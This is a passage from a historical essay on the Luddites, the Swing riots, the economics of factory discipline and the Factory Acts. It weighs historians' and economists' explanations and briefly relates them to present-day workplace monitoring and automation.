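The knitters won concessions that they could not keep. Two weeks after the attack at Arnold, hosiers meeting in Nottingham recommended the old prices for all full-fashioned work, and frame-breaking stopped for the summer. A second meeting in November improved the terms, and some firms added sixpence a pair for black silk stockings. The workmen then published a letter thanking by name the firms that had signed, which implied that those firms' frames were now safe. But no one could make the other hosiers pay, and whenever it became clear that many hosiers would ignore the agreement, the attacks resumed.

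In the spring of 1812 the knitters petitioned Parliament for a law to regulate the trade, gathering more than 10,000 signatures within days. The House of Lords rejected the bill in July. Frame-breaking returned to the Midlands in 1814, and to Leicestershire in the autumn of 1816.

### Cloth finishers in Yorkshire

The Yorkshire Luddites were mostly croppers, skilled men who trimmed the raised surface of woollen cloth smooth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. Many worked in small finishing shops around Huddersfield and Leeds. Their work was threatened by the gig mill, which raised the surface of the cloth, and the shearing frame, which cut it. The frame cut less well than hand shears but took far less skill to operate. In 1809 Parliament repealed an old law that had banned the gig mill.

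The Luddites here demanded that owners take their machines down. One letter writer gave a Mr Smith until the end of the following week to remove "those detestable Shearing Frames". He warned that Ludd would otherwise send at least 300 men to destroy them, and would burn the buildings too if the men had the trouble of coming so far. On 22 February 1812 about a hundred men with blackened faces smashed the frames in two workshops near Huddersfield. Their leader then called the roll by number instead of name. At Honley they destroyed a frame that its owner had already dismantled, but left all his hand shears undamaged.

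By early April most of the small masters had taken down their frames or lost them. They did not try to put them back while the danger lasted, and this was the croppers' one success. Many of these masters had bought frames reluctantly, because they could not compete with the large mills without them. The croppers therefore had to stop the large mills as well.

On 9 April a crowd of about 300 wrecked the machinery at Joseph Foster's mill near Wakefield. William Cartwright was better prepared at Rawfolds, where he had built up the windows with flagstones and kept soldiers in the mill every night. A large force attacked with sledgehammers and axes on the night of 11 April (Randall gives the 12th) and retreated under heavy fire, leaving behind two men who died of their wounds. Later that month, gunmen killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from market, but the large mills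 kept their shearing frames.

### Weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire

In the cotton districts, the Luddites targeted steam-powered looms. Handloom weavers, whose earnings were already falling, could see that these looms would end weaving at home. They tried to persuade manufacturers to restrict their use and turned to violence when that failed.

A writer who signed as "General Justice" told Thomas Garside, a Stockport manufacturer, that his group was "fully Determin'd to Destroy both Dressing Machines and Steam looms". (Dressing machines prepared the yarn for weaving.) He said they had planned to burn Garside's factory but held off because other masters rented parts of the building and would have suffered too. He gave Garside seven days to remove the machines.

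These attacks were bigger and more open than those in the Midlands, and hungry people who were not weavers joined in. On 14 April 1812, the day after food riots in Macclesfield, a crowd in Stockport broke the windows of several weaving factories. More than 3,000 people then broke into Goodair's, the largest target, and destroyed its looms. For days afterwards, two men in women's clothes who called themselves "General Ludd's wives" led people around the district, attacking factory owners' property and demanding food and money. At Middleton, guards at Daniel Burton's mill fatally shot five rioters. The dead from the fighting there included two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier, but only two cotton workers.

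Soon afterwards, Burton's firm announced that it would stop using its looms. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held some 170 steam looms, causing a loss of more than £6,000. Randall considers stopping the looms at these two mills the weavers' only gain, since no manufacturer agreed to limit the use of power looms.

### Did they fear the factory?

E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) makes the best case that the Luddites were fighting factory discipline. Thompson saw the factory system, new machinery and unrestricted competition as ways employers were destroying the customs of a trade. In a passage that Randall quotes, he placed Luddism "at the crisis-point in the abrogation of paternalist legislation", when Parliament was removing old protections and leaving working people to the market. His account fits Yorkshire, where the repeal of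 1809 had ended the croppers' legal case against the gig mill. It also helps explain why so many people who were not croppers or weavers joined the attacks.

The Luddites' targets also offer some evidence that they were fighting factory discipline. The croppers moved from attacking small workshops to attacking large mills, and in Lancashire almost all the machines the Luddites objected to were in factories. Earlier Lancashire rioters had distinguished even more clearly between home and factory machines. *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) describes the attacks of 1778–80 on the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun many threads at once. The rioters spared jennies with twenty-four spindles or fewer, which people could use at home, and destroyed larger ones that suited only a factory.

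But workers could oppose factories without objecting to factory discipline. The croppers first attacked shearing frames in small workshops, and a cropper who lost his trade to a frame would not be in the mill for an overlooker to watch. The jenny rioters may have feared competition from larger machines rather than factory discipline, and Hobsbawm warned against reading too much into their choice. The steam loom threatened both a handloom weaver's income and his independence, so his attack on it in 1812 does not show which mattered more to him. The letters to Rowbottom, Smith and Garside, as Randall quotes them, are about prices and machines and do not mention hours, fines or overlookers. Thompson's argument therefore holds for the wider loss of custom and security, but the evidence that Luddites were resisting supervision is thin.

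### Bargaining by riot

Hobsbawm, a Marxist historian, wanted to counter the machine-breakers' reputation for blind rage. He called their method "collective bargaining by riot" and distinguished two kinds of machine-breaking. Some workers objected to a new machine because it threatened their jobs or standing. Others had nothing against the machine, and broke it because it was valuable to an employer they were in a wage dispute with. He placed the Midlands Luddites in the second group.

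He argues that framework knitters found it hard to strike because they worked in scattered villages and had no strike fund, so some of them would soon go back to work or take the strikers' jobs. Breaking the frames stopped production whatever the less committed knitters did. It cost the employer capital as well as profit, and the threat remained after the riot was over. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham explained that one firm was facing a strike instead because most of its knitters owned their frames and could hurt it simply by refusing to work. Other firms controlled their workers by renting them frames, and the clerk thought that breaking frames was probably the most effective weapon against those firms.

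The method had a record of success. West Country weavers destroyed cloth and tools in 1726–27 and won something like a collective contract. Wiltshire cloth finishers rioted in 1802, and according to an 1816 petition, Trowbridge had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war. Hobsbawm could not separate the effect of the riots from many employers' reluctance to buy expensive machines. He also thought that riots could at most delay the new machines, and could not stop industrial capitalism as a whole.

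Hobsbawm's phrase "collective bargaining by riot" describes the Midlands well, with their price lists and public letters of thanks. It is less convincing for Yorkshire, where Randall argues that employers were no longer willing to negotiate. Men such as Cartwright had campaigned to repeal the old laws and expected the croppers to be redundant soon. After the attack on Cartwright's mill failed, the violence there escalated to murder.

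### Troops, the gallows and the York trials

Between 14 November and 9 December 1811 the government sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham. Ryder told the Commons that no local disturbance had ever required so many. By May 1812 about 7,000 soldiers were stationed in and around Manchester, 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire. Hobsbawm gives a similar total of 12,000 and notes that this was more than Wellington had taken to fight the French in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Randall cites an estimate of perhaps 35,000, including the local militia.

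*The Frame Breaking Act* of 20 March 1812 made it a capital crime to break a stocking or lace frame, or to force a way into a building to break one. Ministers also suspected knitters of helping to destroy the frames they rented, and the Act required anyone with another person's frame in the house to report damage to the owner within twenty-four hours and to a magistrate within forty-eight.

Opponents of the bill argued that offenders escaped prosecution because witnesses would not come forward, and that witnesses would be even less willing if their evidence could hang a neighbour. The Act of 1788 already allowed fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, but speakers in Hansard's *Frame Work Bill* debate of 17 February pointed out that nobody had been prosecuted under it. Nottingham's town clerk had also heard from his own informers that they would stop if the bill passed. That March,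 a Nottingham court convicted five men of offences committed before the new law and transported them under the old one. Randall considers the new Act useless for prosecutions, but he thinks that it and the extra troops frightened the Midlands into an uneasy quiet.

This Act covered only the stocking and lace trades, so the best-known executions came under other laws. The official record of the York trials, *Report of proceedings under Commissions of Oyer & Terminer and Gaol Delivery*, lists sixty-four people accused of crimes connected with the disturbances. The court sat from 2 to 12 January 1813. Eight croppers were charged with riotously beginning to demolish Rawfolds mill, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *The trial of the men accused of attacking Rawfolds Mill* (2013). The authorities hanged three men for Horsfall's murder and then, on 16 January, fourteen more for Rawfolds and other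 offences (dates from Executed Today's *14 Luddites at York*, 2013). But in Lancashire, a court acquitted dozens of accused Luddites in 1812, and the government offered pardons to men who swore loyalty.

Parliament replaced the death penalty for frame-breaking with transportation in December 1813, then restored it in 1817 with *Punishment of persons destroying stocking or lace frames*. It is unclear how much repression helped end the movement. Binfield credits the soldiers and spies, but also the lifting of the blockade, some concessions on wages and machines, and cheaper food.

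### Threshing machines and other jobs

The best statistical evidence on why people break machines comes from the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32, a later revolt by farm workers. Labourers across 45 counties burned farm buildings, attacked officials and broke threshing machines, which separate grain from chaff. Hand threshing had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) examined whether the machines caused the riots.

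"Rage Against the Machines", by Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, uses farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers to locate threshing machines, and matches them with more than 3,000 Swing riots across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one. After controlling for population density, the share of farm workers, distance from the first riot and other factors, each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

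This comparison could mislead if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so Caprettini and Voth used soil type to predict where machines would be. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. The 1830 riots could not have changed the soil, and parishes with lighter soil had not been more riotous than others before the machines spread. Using this method, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each additional recorded machine caused about 6.5 more riots.

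That number is too large to take literally. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had advertisements mentioning one. If the sources missed machines at the same rate everywhere, there were about nine machines for every one recorded, and the effect falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine. This is still more than twice the average number of riots per parish. The result is convincing evidence of the direction of the effect, though not of its exact size.

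Labourers seem to have rioted less over machines where they could find other work. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing towns. In the closer half, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong, perhaps because a displaced labourer could move to town instead of rioting. They call this result suggestive because the soil method was too weak to use on half the sample. Parishes near towns may also have differed in other ways, such as farm wages. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, leaving labourers without a cow or a few sheep to fall back on.

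Lancashire's spinning riots support the same conclusion. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond observed that riots against spinning machines ended after 1779 because the people the machines displaced found other work. The growing demand for weavers makes this plausible, though it does not prove that the same people found the new jobs. Hobsbawm argued more generally that employers usually introduced machines when trade was good and workers could find other employment. By the next slump, he argued, a new workforce was running the machines, and the workers it had replaced had little power to stop their use.

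He also noted that the poorest rioters may have had the most lasting success. The labourers of 1830 soon lost their wage increases, and courts passed 252 death sentences, but threshing machines did not come back on anything like the old scale.

### What Luddism is a precedent for

The Luddites were responding to employers who used machinery to cut pay, hire less-trained people or replace workers. The nearest equivalent today is a system that sets the price of each task or takes over the task. Software that only records when someone is at a desk is more like Crowley's time-sheets, and a worker who tricks it is more like the men who claimed a right to loiter.

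Several writers have reclaimed the Luddite name for present-day workers. The journalist Brian Merchant, in his 2023 book *Blood in the Machine*, compares the Luddites with Amazon warehouse workers and Uber drivers, and has since extended the comparison to people whose jobs AI threatens. Gavin Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) treats the Luddites as the start of a long history of workers opposing technology for good reasons. Both reject using "Luddite" for someone who simply dislikes machines, and historians generally agree. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, concludes that the protesters mostly objected to what machinery did to labour and society, not to innovation itself.

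The Luddite comparison suits Uber drivers better than warehouse workers. A driver who supplies the car, is paid by the piece and sees the rate fall as more drivers join has much in common with a knitter of 1811, including the dispute over how the work is counted. Few Luddites worked under conditions like those of a warehouse worker whose scanner times each task. The Luddites' grievances would become relevant to that worker if scores began to set pay or the employer used the recordings to automate the job.

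## Why did factory discipline win?

By the middle of the nineteenth century, British textile mills made all their workers arrive at fixed hours and obey strict rules of conduct. This outcome was not certain at the start, because some early employers ran factories without much discipline. In his UC Davis chapter, Gregory Clark gives the example of Henry Houldsworth, whose Manchester spinners in 1795 worked hand-driven machines at piece rates, did little on Monday and Tuesday, and worked extra hours at the end of the week. By 1816 Houldsworth was enforcing a 75-hour week in his powered mills in Scotland.

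Hundreds of mills in a small area sold much the same yarn and cloth. An owner who imposed unpopular rules for no benefit should have lost workers and money to one without them, so discipline must have benefited employers. If we know how, we can judge where employers will persist with AI monitoring against their workers' wishes, and whether those workers will come to accept it.

### Four explanations

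David Landes thought factories won because only power-driven machinery could beat the low cost of home production. *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* (Berg, 1988) quotes his explanation that the factory succeeded in Britain because of "not the wish, but the muscle: the machines and the engines". On this view, machinery made discipline necessary, since a worker who wandered off left expensive equipment idle. The cotton manufacturer Ashworth said that a labourer who lays down his spade makes eighteen pence of capital useless, while a mill hand who leaves makes £100,000 useless.

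The economist Stephen Marglin argued in "What Do Bosses Do?" (1974) that the factory succeeded because it gave owners control over workers, and that better machinery explained hardly any of its success. He pointed out that jenny spinners, handloom weavers and file-makers used similar equipment in cottages and in factories. In his account, factory owners, instead of workers, decided when and how hard people worked, which let the owners keep a larger share of what was produced. Marglin (1984), in *Knowledge and Power*, restated the argument about the division of labour, which he thought owed more to the control it gave capitalists than to any gain in efficiency that everyone shared.

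The economist Oliver Williamson thought the factory won because it was a cheaper way to organise work, whatever machines it used. An employer with workers under one roof could check quality, prevent theft, save on transport and keep smaller stocks of half-finished goods.

Clark argues that discipline made people work harder than they would have chosen to, and that they accepted it for the higher pay. He wrote in the abstract of his 1994 article, on which he based the UC Davis chapter, that "Workers effectively hired capitalists to make them work harder."

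Marglin's account faces an old objection from the economist Paul Samuelson that if the boss adds nothing, workers could set up for themselves or hire the capital themselves. Berg answers that many could not, because master manufacturers lent money to outworkers, who then had to keep working for the lender. She also describes how the owners of one machine helped confine it to factories. Richard Arkwright's first water frame, a spinning machine he patented in 1769, was small and turned by a handle, and a replica in London's Science Museum spins well. Arkwright's partnership licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made sense only in a water-powered mill. A historian whom Berg quotes thinks the partners did this because cottagers would have copied a small version at home. By the time Arkwright lost the patent in 1785, nobody thought of building it smaller. The replica doesn't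 show whether hand-turned frames would have been profitable, but Landes cannot assume that the machine required a large mill.

The new machines were far less common in France than in England, which counts against Landes's further claim that they were too good for anyone to resist. On the eve of the French Revolution England had about 20,000 jennies and 200 Arkwright-type mills, while France had fewer than 900 jennies and eight water-frame mills. Resistance in England was also stronger than Landes allowed. In 1779 a crowd attacked ten factories and effectively destroyed Birkacre, a mill in which Arkwright was a partner. Arkwright prepared his mill at Cromford for a siege. A letter from the village describes 1,500 small arms, a battery of cannon loaded with grapeshot and 500 spears, with 5,000 or 6,000 men ready to assemble within an hour.

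*The Coevolution of Technology and Organization* (Langlois, 1996) reports the objection to Williamson that merchants already allowed for theft by paying home workers less. Manufacturers built workshops to guard especially valuable materials, such as Spanish wool. They built few others before powered machinery arrived, which suggests that theft and poor quality usually cost them less than a workshop would have.

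### How much more did factory workers produce?

These objections don't settle how much each advantage was worth, so Clark tried to measure it. He reasoned that if employers used discipline only to coordinate people, factory workers should have produced about as much per week as independent workers with the same equipment. If discipline forced them to work harder, they should have produced more.

Clark found that factory workers in the early nineteenth century earned about 60 per cent more a week than home or workshop workers using the same technique, and about 17 per cent more per piece. Since a piece worker's weekly output equals weekly pay divided by the rate per piece, the factory workers produced 1.6 / 1.17 = 1.37 times as much a week, which Clark rounds to a third more. He estimated that at the old pace they would have worked 45 to 53 hours a week instead of the 60 to 70 that mills demanded.

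Most of the extra 60 per cent was therefore pay for extra work. Clark interprets the extra 17 per cent per piece as compensation for an unpleasant way of working, and discipline is the obvious candidate for what made it unpleasant. Leaving home or living in a town is a less likely explanation, because workers in the free-and-easy workshops had also left home but earned no more per piece than home workers.

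The increase in effort is less certain than the increase in output. A weaver who also had a cow and a hayfield produced less cloth, but he may have worked as many hours as a mill hand. Clark replies that if specialising paid, independent workers would have specialised without an overlooker. But what they should have done does not show how hard they worked. Langlois notes that outworkers often worked about as hard as factory workers, and by the 1830s handloom weavers reputedly worked longer days than mill workers.

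Clark's other evidence comes from British experiments in the early twentieth century, which avoid this problem because they compared the same workers under different conditions. Eight workers on piece rates produced 7.6 per cent more on days when they had to work in silence. In a group of ten, the experimenters isolated one worker at a time, and the isolated worker produced 36.4 per cent more than when sitting with the others. Workers greatly disliked both arrangements. The groups were small and the rules concerned talking, not hours, but the results confirm that supervision can raise output even among workers already paid by output.

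### Two weaving mills

Clark imagined two competing weaving mills to estimate the value of coordination alone. At Arkwright Mills, everyone works the same eleven hours a day, six days a week, for a total of 66 hours. Freedom Mills opens for 13.2 hours a day and requires each worker to finish 66 hours' worth of cloth by the end of the week. Workers there can take any one day off or start up to 2.2 hours late every morning, and they can talk and wander about as long as they finish their cloth.

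This freedom costs the owner money in three ways. He has to pay supervisors for longer days, burn more coal for power and heating, and keep more unfinished work between the stages of production so that nobody runs out. No worker can get more than 13.2 hours ahead of another, so 13.2 hours' extra stock at each stage is enough. Clark put the total cost at about 3 per cent of the wage bill. An employer who saved 3 per cent of wages by imposing strict hours could not afford to pay 17 per cent more per piece for them. This is strong evidence against the idea that mills needed discipline to keep the work flowing, and so against both Landes and Williamson.

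The extra effort saved much more because it spread the cost of the machinery over more cloth. By 1840 capital costs in power weaving were about 35 per cent of wages. The table uses that figure to compare a strict mill with a free one where workers also choose how much to produce. The free mill therefore needs 37 per cent more looms and floor space to make the same cloth. The strict mill's wage bill is set at 100.

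| Cost of the same cloth | Strict mill | Free mill |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 100 | 85 |
| Machinery and buildings | 35 | 48 |
| Looser hours | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **135** | **136** |

On these rough figures, the two mills come out almost level. Clark's estimate was more favourable to discipline. He thought a strict weaving mill could afford to pay up to 25 per cent more per piece. Capital costs were higher in spinning, so strict mills had a bigger advantage there. Without the machinery costs in the table, the strict mill pays 100 against the free mill's 88 and goes out of business. Discipline was therefore profitable only above a certain level of investment per worker, which would explain why Houldsworth changed his methods when he changed his machines. He said that a hand spinner's steadiness "was not of the same importance" because the hand spinner's machine tied up much less capital.

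### The price of being late

Clark also compared the fine for lateness with the employer's loss from it. He argued that in a competitive labour market, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection should equal that loss, because an employer who charged more would lose profitable workers to rivals.

A typical fine for arriving five minutes late was two hours' pay, or 3.6 per cent of a week's wages. To estimate what lateness cost employers, Clark imagined a factory that stayed open an extra hour so that workers could start up to an hour late, and charged them the cost of doing so. If everyone used the option, each would pay 0.023 per cent of a week's wages per day. If only one worker in ten did, the charge for coming an hour late would be nine minutes' pay. The actual fine was thirteen times as large, for a delay of only five minutes. A low chance of being caught can't explain the difference,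 because a gatekeeper misses few latecomers.

In some Lancashire weaving sheds, temporary weavers came to the mill each morning and took over the looms of any permanent weaver who was late. In one case, a weaver who was five minutes late lost the looms for the day. Late weavers lost a day's earnings, but the owner lost almost nothing because the looms kept running.

Employers were clearly doing more than recovering their costs. Clark thinks they deliberately made slacking expensive. Marglin could reply that powerful employers overcharged because they could, and that those who kept the fines profited from them. That explains the lock-out less well, which many employers preferred because they feared prosecution over fines under the Truck Acts. An employer who shut out a piece worker for two hours collected nothing and lost the output. He would do that only if he expected it to make everyone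 else come on time.

### Why the potters kept their freedom

If Clark is right, discipline should have appeared where machinery was expensive, and if the coordination theory is right, it should have appeared where work was complicated. Most cotton mills had both, so we can't use them to tell which mattered, but potteries had complicated work and very little machinery.

A simple piece of earthenware could pass through 29 pairs of hands, from washing the flint to packing the crates. To let workers come and go freely, the owner needed a stock of unfinished goods between stages. Suppose a factory has N stages, a weekly output worth Q and a weekly wage bill of wL. A week's stock at every stage is then worth QN, or N/b times the wage bill, where b is the share of wages in the value of output. A high N/b means that uncoordinated work is expensive relative to wages.

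Clark calculated N/b as 31 for power weaving, with 3.5 stages and a wage share of 0.112. Pottery had at least 20 stages, even with each team counted as one group, and a wage share of about 0.5, so its N/b was 40. Pottery owners therefore had at least as much reason as weaving mill owners to make everyone keep the same hours. Yet in the 1840s some potteries opened for 84 hours a week while people probably worked no more than 63. A factory inspector reported "hardly any supervision" in 1908, and a potter said in 1931 that there was still no set time for starting or stopping.

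The pin factories of Warrington fit the same pattern. They divided the work into 14 steps, used simple hand-powered machinery and let workers come and go within a day of 13 hours or more. Fewer than half of the workers turned up on Mondays in 1843. Miners also took days off as they pleased, since an owner could make up for a slow hewer by giving each man a shorter stretch of the coal face.

Some early employers fit Clark's account less neatly. Crowley timed his ironworkers to the minute in 1700, long before powered looms, but he paid them by the day, so he could not rely on a piece rate to make them work. Josiah Wedgwood imposed rules and fines on potters, whose trade should not have needed them if Clark is right, though the potters returned to their old ways without him, as Clark would expect if the rules were unprofitable.

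### Did workers lack self-control?

Clark recognised a problem with his own explanation. If workers wanted the higher earnings, Freedom Mills could have provided them without an overlooker. It could have set a weekly quota equal to the strict mill's output and let people choose their hours, or charged a fixed weekly rent for each machine, so that idle workers lost money. Cutlery grinders in Sheffield paid similar fixed rents for power and floor space until at least the 1890s, at about a third of their net wage.

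Clark inferred that workers wanted the money but could not make themselves work for it. Starting five minutes late one morning makes no noticeable difference to a week's pay, and neither does the next five minutes. A dieter has the same trouble with each extra bite. Locking the gate on latecomers turned the small, distant loss into a large, immediate one. Clark called this part of his argument speculation.

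Langlois discusses another plausible explanation, from the economist William Lazonick, who thought workers kept to a customary level of effort because they did not trust employers to share the gains. McConnel and Kennedy's spinners seem to have behaved this way, since they produced more after the firm accepted stable piece rates. If distrust was the obstacle, a rate workers could rely on would have worked better than locking the factory gate.

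Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, tested the self-control idea at a data-entry office in Mysore, India. Over eight months they followed 102 full-time workers who earned 0.03 rupees for each field they typed accurately, plus a small fee for turning up. On randomly chosen days, workers could set themselves a target, or refuse one by choosing zero. Those who met their target earned the normal rate, and those who missed it earned half the normal rate on everything they typed that day. For the same output, a target could never raise a worker's pay, so someone who only wanted money and trusted himself to work would always have chosen zero.

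Workers who were present chose a real target 36 per cent of the time. Offering the choice raised average output by 2 per cent, which implies a rise of about 6 per cent on the days when people accepted a target. A pay rise of 18 per cent would have had the same effect. People also typed more as payday approached, with output 8 per cent higher at the end of the pay week than at the beginning. The workers whose output rose most before payday were 49 per cent more likely to choose targets, which suggests that they knew their own weakness. In a survey of 70 workers at the end, 73 per cent agreed that rules against absence would be good because the rules would help them come to work more often.

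One result did not fit the theory. Someone who plans to work hard tomorrow but weakens in the morning should choose targets more often the evening before, yet workers chose them about equally often in the evening and in the morning. Kaur and colleagues suggest that workers were unsure in the evening how the next day would go, since the network sometimes slowed down and some had long commutes.

On other days the researchers imposed a target instead of offering one. The middle and high targets raised output by about 4 and 6 per cent, but earnings did not rise significantly because workers missed the targets more often and lost half their pay on those days. When workers chose their own targets the evening before, their earnings rose by 3 per cent.

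The experiment makes Clark's psychological explanation believable. Some people will accept a penalty to make themselves work, and his weavers, who idled on Monday and worked through Friday night for Saturday's pay, may have been among them. But the effect was 6 per cent, not 37, and people turned the offer down nearly two-thirds of the time. The data-entry workers also chose each day whether to have a target and how high to set it, while mill hands could not choose when they were supervised.

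### Did workers hire their bosses?

Clark concluded that the mill worker was "in no sense exploited by the introduction of discipline", because workers chose it and earned more for it. This is the most disputable part of his argument, since the people who entered the mills often had little choice.

Children had the least choice, and the early mills relied heavily on them. Their parents usually made the decision to send them. According to Galbi, many managers said that poor parents pressed them to take children under twelve, though managers had an obvious reason to blame the parents. Many adults in the mills had also started as children. Fine spinners were the best-paid ordinary workers in the trade, and in a sample of 837 of them in Manchester in 1832, the average age was 32 and the average starting age was 9.8. When these men stayed in the mill as adults, they were choosing the only working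 life they had known since they were nine or ten.

Clark can reply that employers' power over women and children is not enough to explain discipline, because many women and children worked without it in pin-making, file-cutting, straw-plaiting and the potteries. But this doesn't show that the children in cotton mills agreed to discipline.

Employers could also make it hard to leave. They circulated blacklists and prosecuted people who broke their contracts, and some bound workers for years. Henry and Edmund Ashworth required the children of families who moved north to agree to stay for three years, at wages that rose each year, to repay the trouble of teaching them. Clark's best answer is that an employer who could force people to stay would not have needed to pay them 17 per cent more per piece than they could earn elsewhere. Workers in Manchester, who had a hundred mills within walking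 distance, did leave in large numbers, so blacklists evidently failed to stop them. Clark's answer is weaker for an isolated mill village, where the employer also owned the houses.

Even a worker with a hundred employers to choose from had little choice of rules. Even if the owners never colluded, by the middle of the century a textile worker who left one strict mill would find the same hours and the same locked gate at the next. Clark would say that this proves his point, because an owner who offered freedom could have hired people for less per piece, and some mill would have done so if enough workers had preferred that bargain. This is persuasive up to a point, but a single worker who would gladly have taken less money for more freedom still could not get that bargain inside a powered mill.

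The alternatives outside the mill were also getting worse. The jenny helped cottagers in the textile districts for about ten years, but it took work from women and children in farming areas, where hand spinning had helped the rural poor survive. Ralph Mather complained in 1780 that Arkwright's machines needed only children and an overlooker to do the work of ten adults. Later, handloom weavers' earnings collapsed too. So even with the premium that mills paid over home earnings, workers may have been worse off than they or their parents had been before the machines arrived.

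Clark can fairly say that machines, not discipline, destroyed the old trades, and that Freedom Mills would have ruined the hand spinner as thoroughly as Arkwright Mills. But this also means that many people took factory jobs because their old livelihoods were disappearing, and Clark's word "hired" suggests a freer choice than they had. The word is much less accurate for a nine-year-old or a ruined weaver than for an adult in Manchester in 1838 who moved between mills looking for better pay.

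Clark's measurements are more convincing than this conclusion. Employers profited from discipline mainly because it raised output per worker and per machine, and they shared part of the gain through higher pay.

### When resistance should fade

If Landes is right, people resist for as long as they can earn a living the old way. Once machines have made that impossible, the rules come with any available job and fighting them achieves little. Resistance should last about as long as the last generation to know the old trade, and should continue wherever the new machinery can run without the rules.

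By Williamson's reasoning, employers who watch workers to prevent theft, bad work and hold-ups should stop when they find a cheaper way to prevent them, and workers should then have less to resist. But Clark found such small savings from coordination that it can't have been the main reason for factory rules.

Langlois thinks supervision was partly a way to teach people regularity, accuracy and care for machines they didn't own. He compares it with the American South after the Civil War, where farm workers often began as closely supervised wage labourers and later became sharecroppers with much less supervision. On this view both the rules and the resistance should fade as people learn. The mills are poor evidence for this, because most Belfast linen mills were still locking out latecomers in the 1890s, when factory work had been familiar for generations.

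On Clark's account, workers put up with discipline because it earns them higher wages, so resistance should fade while the premium lasts and return if employers cut it. Some people would still object, because they would have worked hard anyway. Crowley's fast workers had this complaint in 1700, when they claimed a right to loiter once they had done enough. Kaur and colleagues similarly argue in a companion paper that firms may end up giving strict contracts to everyone, which leaves people with no self-control problem worse off.

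Marglin would expect no natural end to the conflict, because employers and workers are dividing the same money. Workers might stop resisting when jobs are scarce and start again when employers need them. They would accept the rules only after winning a say in them or a larger share of the money the rules bring in. They could not win either by quitting in a town where every mill had the same rules.

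## What did organised resistance win, and how long did it take?

Workers who could not escape factory rules by changing mills tried to change the rules, and had the most success with the length of the working day. In 1850, nearly eighty years after Arkwright began his mill at Cromford, Parliament fixed the working day of women and young people in textile mills. By then few mill workers still claimed a right to come and go as they pleased, and they argued with employers about how many hours they should work for a day's pay.

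Thompson thought this change took three generations. Masters taught the first generation of factory workers that time mattered. The second formed "short-time committees" to campaign for a ten-hour day, and the third struck for overtime pay. By then, in his view, workers had "accepted the categories of their employers and learned to fight back within them".

Thompson's three generations describe the textile mills fairly well, but other trades moved at their own speed. The second generation is the best documented, because the short-time committees left petitions, pamphlets and an Act of Parliament. London tailors won shorter hours in 1721 and again in 1768, before Arkwright began his mill at Cromford, although both times their midday breaks for dinner and drinking shrank too. Thompson mentions the tailors himself and admits that the evidence "is not wholly clear". The engineers' union of 1851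 comes close to his third generation, because it asked employers to end regular overtime and to pay double when a breakdown made overtime unavoidable. Employers locked its members out in January 1852 and had beaten them by the spring. Meanwhile, many potters still took Mondays off.

### Why the campaign was about children

Few factory workers could put pressure on Parliament directly. Acemoglu and Johnson note that less than 10 per cent of British men could vote before the 1832 Reform Act, which still left most workers out. Most politicians also believed that the state should not limit the hours of grown men, whom they considered free to make their own bargains. They did not apply this argument to children, and the cotton mills could not run without child labour.

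The campaigners therefore asked for a ten-hour limit for everyone under eighteen. A spinner needed young assistants to join broken threads, so he would have to stop too if they went home after ten hours. The history blog richardjohnbr (2011) describes the demand as a way to expose the children's hardship and to shorten the adults' day. Nassau Senior, an Oxford economist who opposed limits on adult hours, thought the second aim was the real one. *Senior vs. Polanyi on the Motivations Behind the 1833 Factory Act* (Özgür, 2012) quotes his claim that the spinners had invented "an utterly unfounded picture" of cruelty. Senior was probably right about the tactic, but 55 mills had admitted to the Factory Commission that they used corporal punishment.

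Parliament had already passed laws on child labour in 1802 and 1819, with little effect. Under the 1802 Act, magistrates were supposed to appoint visitors to inspect mills. According to the University of Oxford's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, these appointments tailed off, visitors rarely reported, and fewer and fewer owners registered their mills.

In 1830 Richard Oastler, a land steward near Huddersfield, began writing to northern newspapers about child workers. In one letter, quoted in EBSCO's *Factory Act*, he called them victims "sacrificed at the shrine of avarice". He compared the mills to colonial slavery, which Parliament was then under pressure to abolish. Short-time committees formed in the textile towns, and the spinners' leader John Doherty ran the one in Manchester. Michael Sadler, a Tory member of Parliament, introduced a ten-hour bill and chaired the 1832 inquiry into mill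 conditions. He lost his seat that December, and Lord Ashley, another Tory, took over.

Parliament passed four main Acts over the next two decades.

| Act | Who it covered | Limits | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1833 | Under-18s in most textile mills | Minimum age 9; 9 hours a day and 48 a week under 13; 12 and 69 under 18; no night work | Four government inspectors; surgeons' certificates of age |
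| 1844 | Women added | 12 hours for women; 6½ for children, who could now start at 8; guards on dangerous machinery | Hours counted from the first child's start, by a public clock |
| 1847 | Women and those aged 13 to 18 | 63 hours a week from July 1847, 58 from May 1848 | The same inspectors |
| 1850 | The same group | Work only between 6 and 6 (or 7 and 7 in winter), ending at 2 on Saturdays; 60 hours a week | Anyone in this group at work outside those times was evidence of an offence |

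### The inspectors of 1833

Mill owners who opposed a ten-hour day persuaded the government to hold a second inquiry, the Factory Commission of 1833. The short-time committees boycotted it, calling it a "Commission for the perpetuation of infanticide". Toms and Shepherd (2017), in *Accounting and social conflict*, argue that the boycott left the owners' evidence almost unanswered. The government then replaced Ashley's bill with its own. It expected mills to employ two sets of children for half a day each, so that adults could work as long as before.

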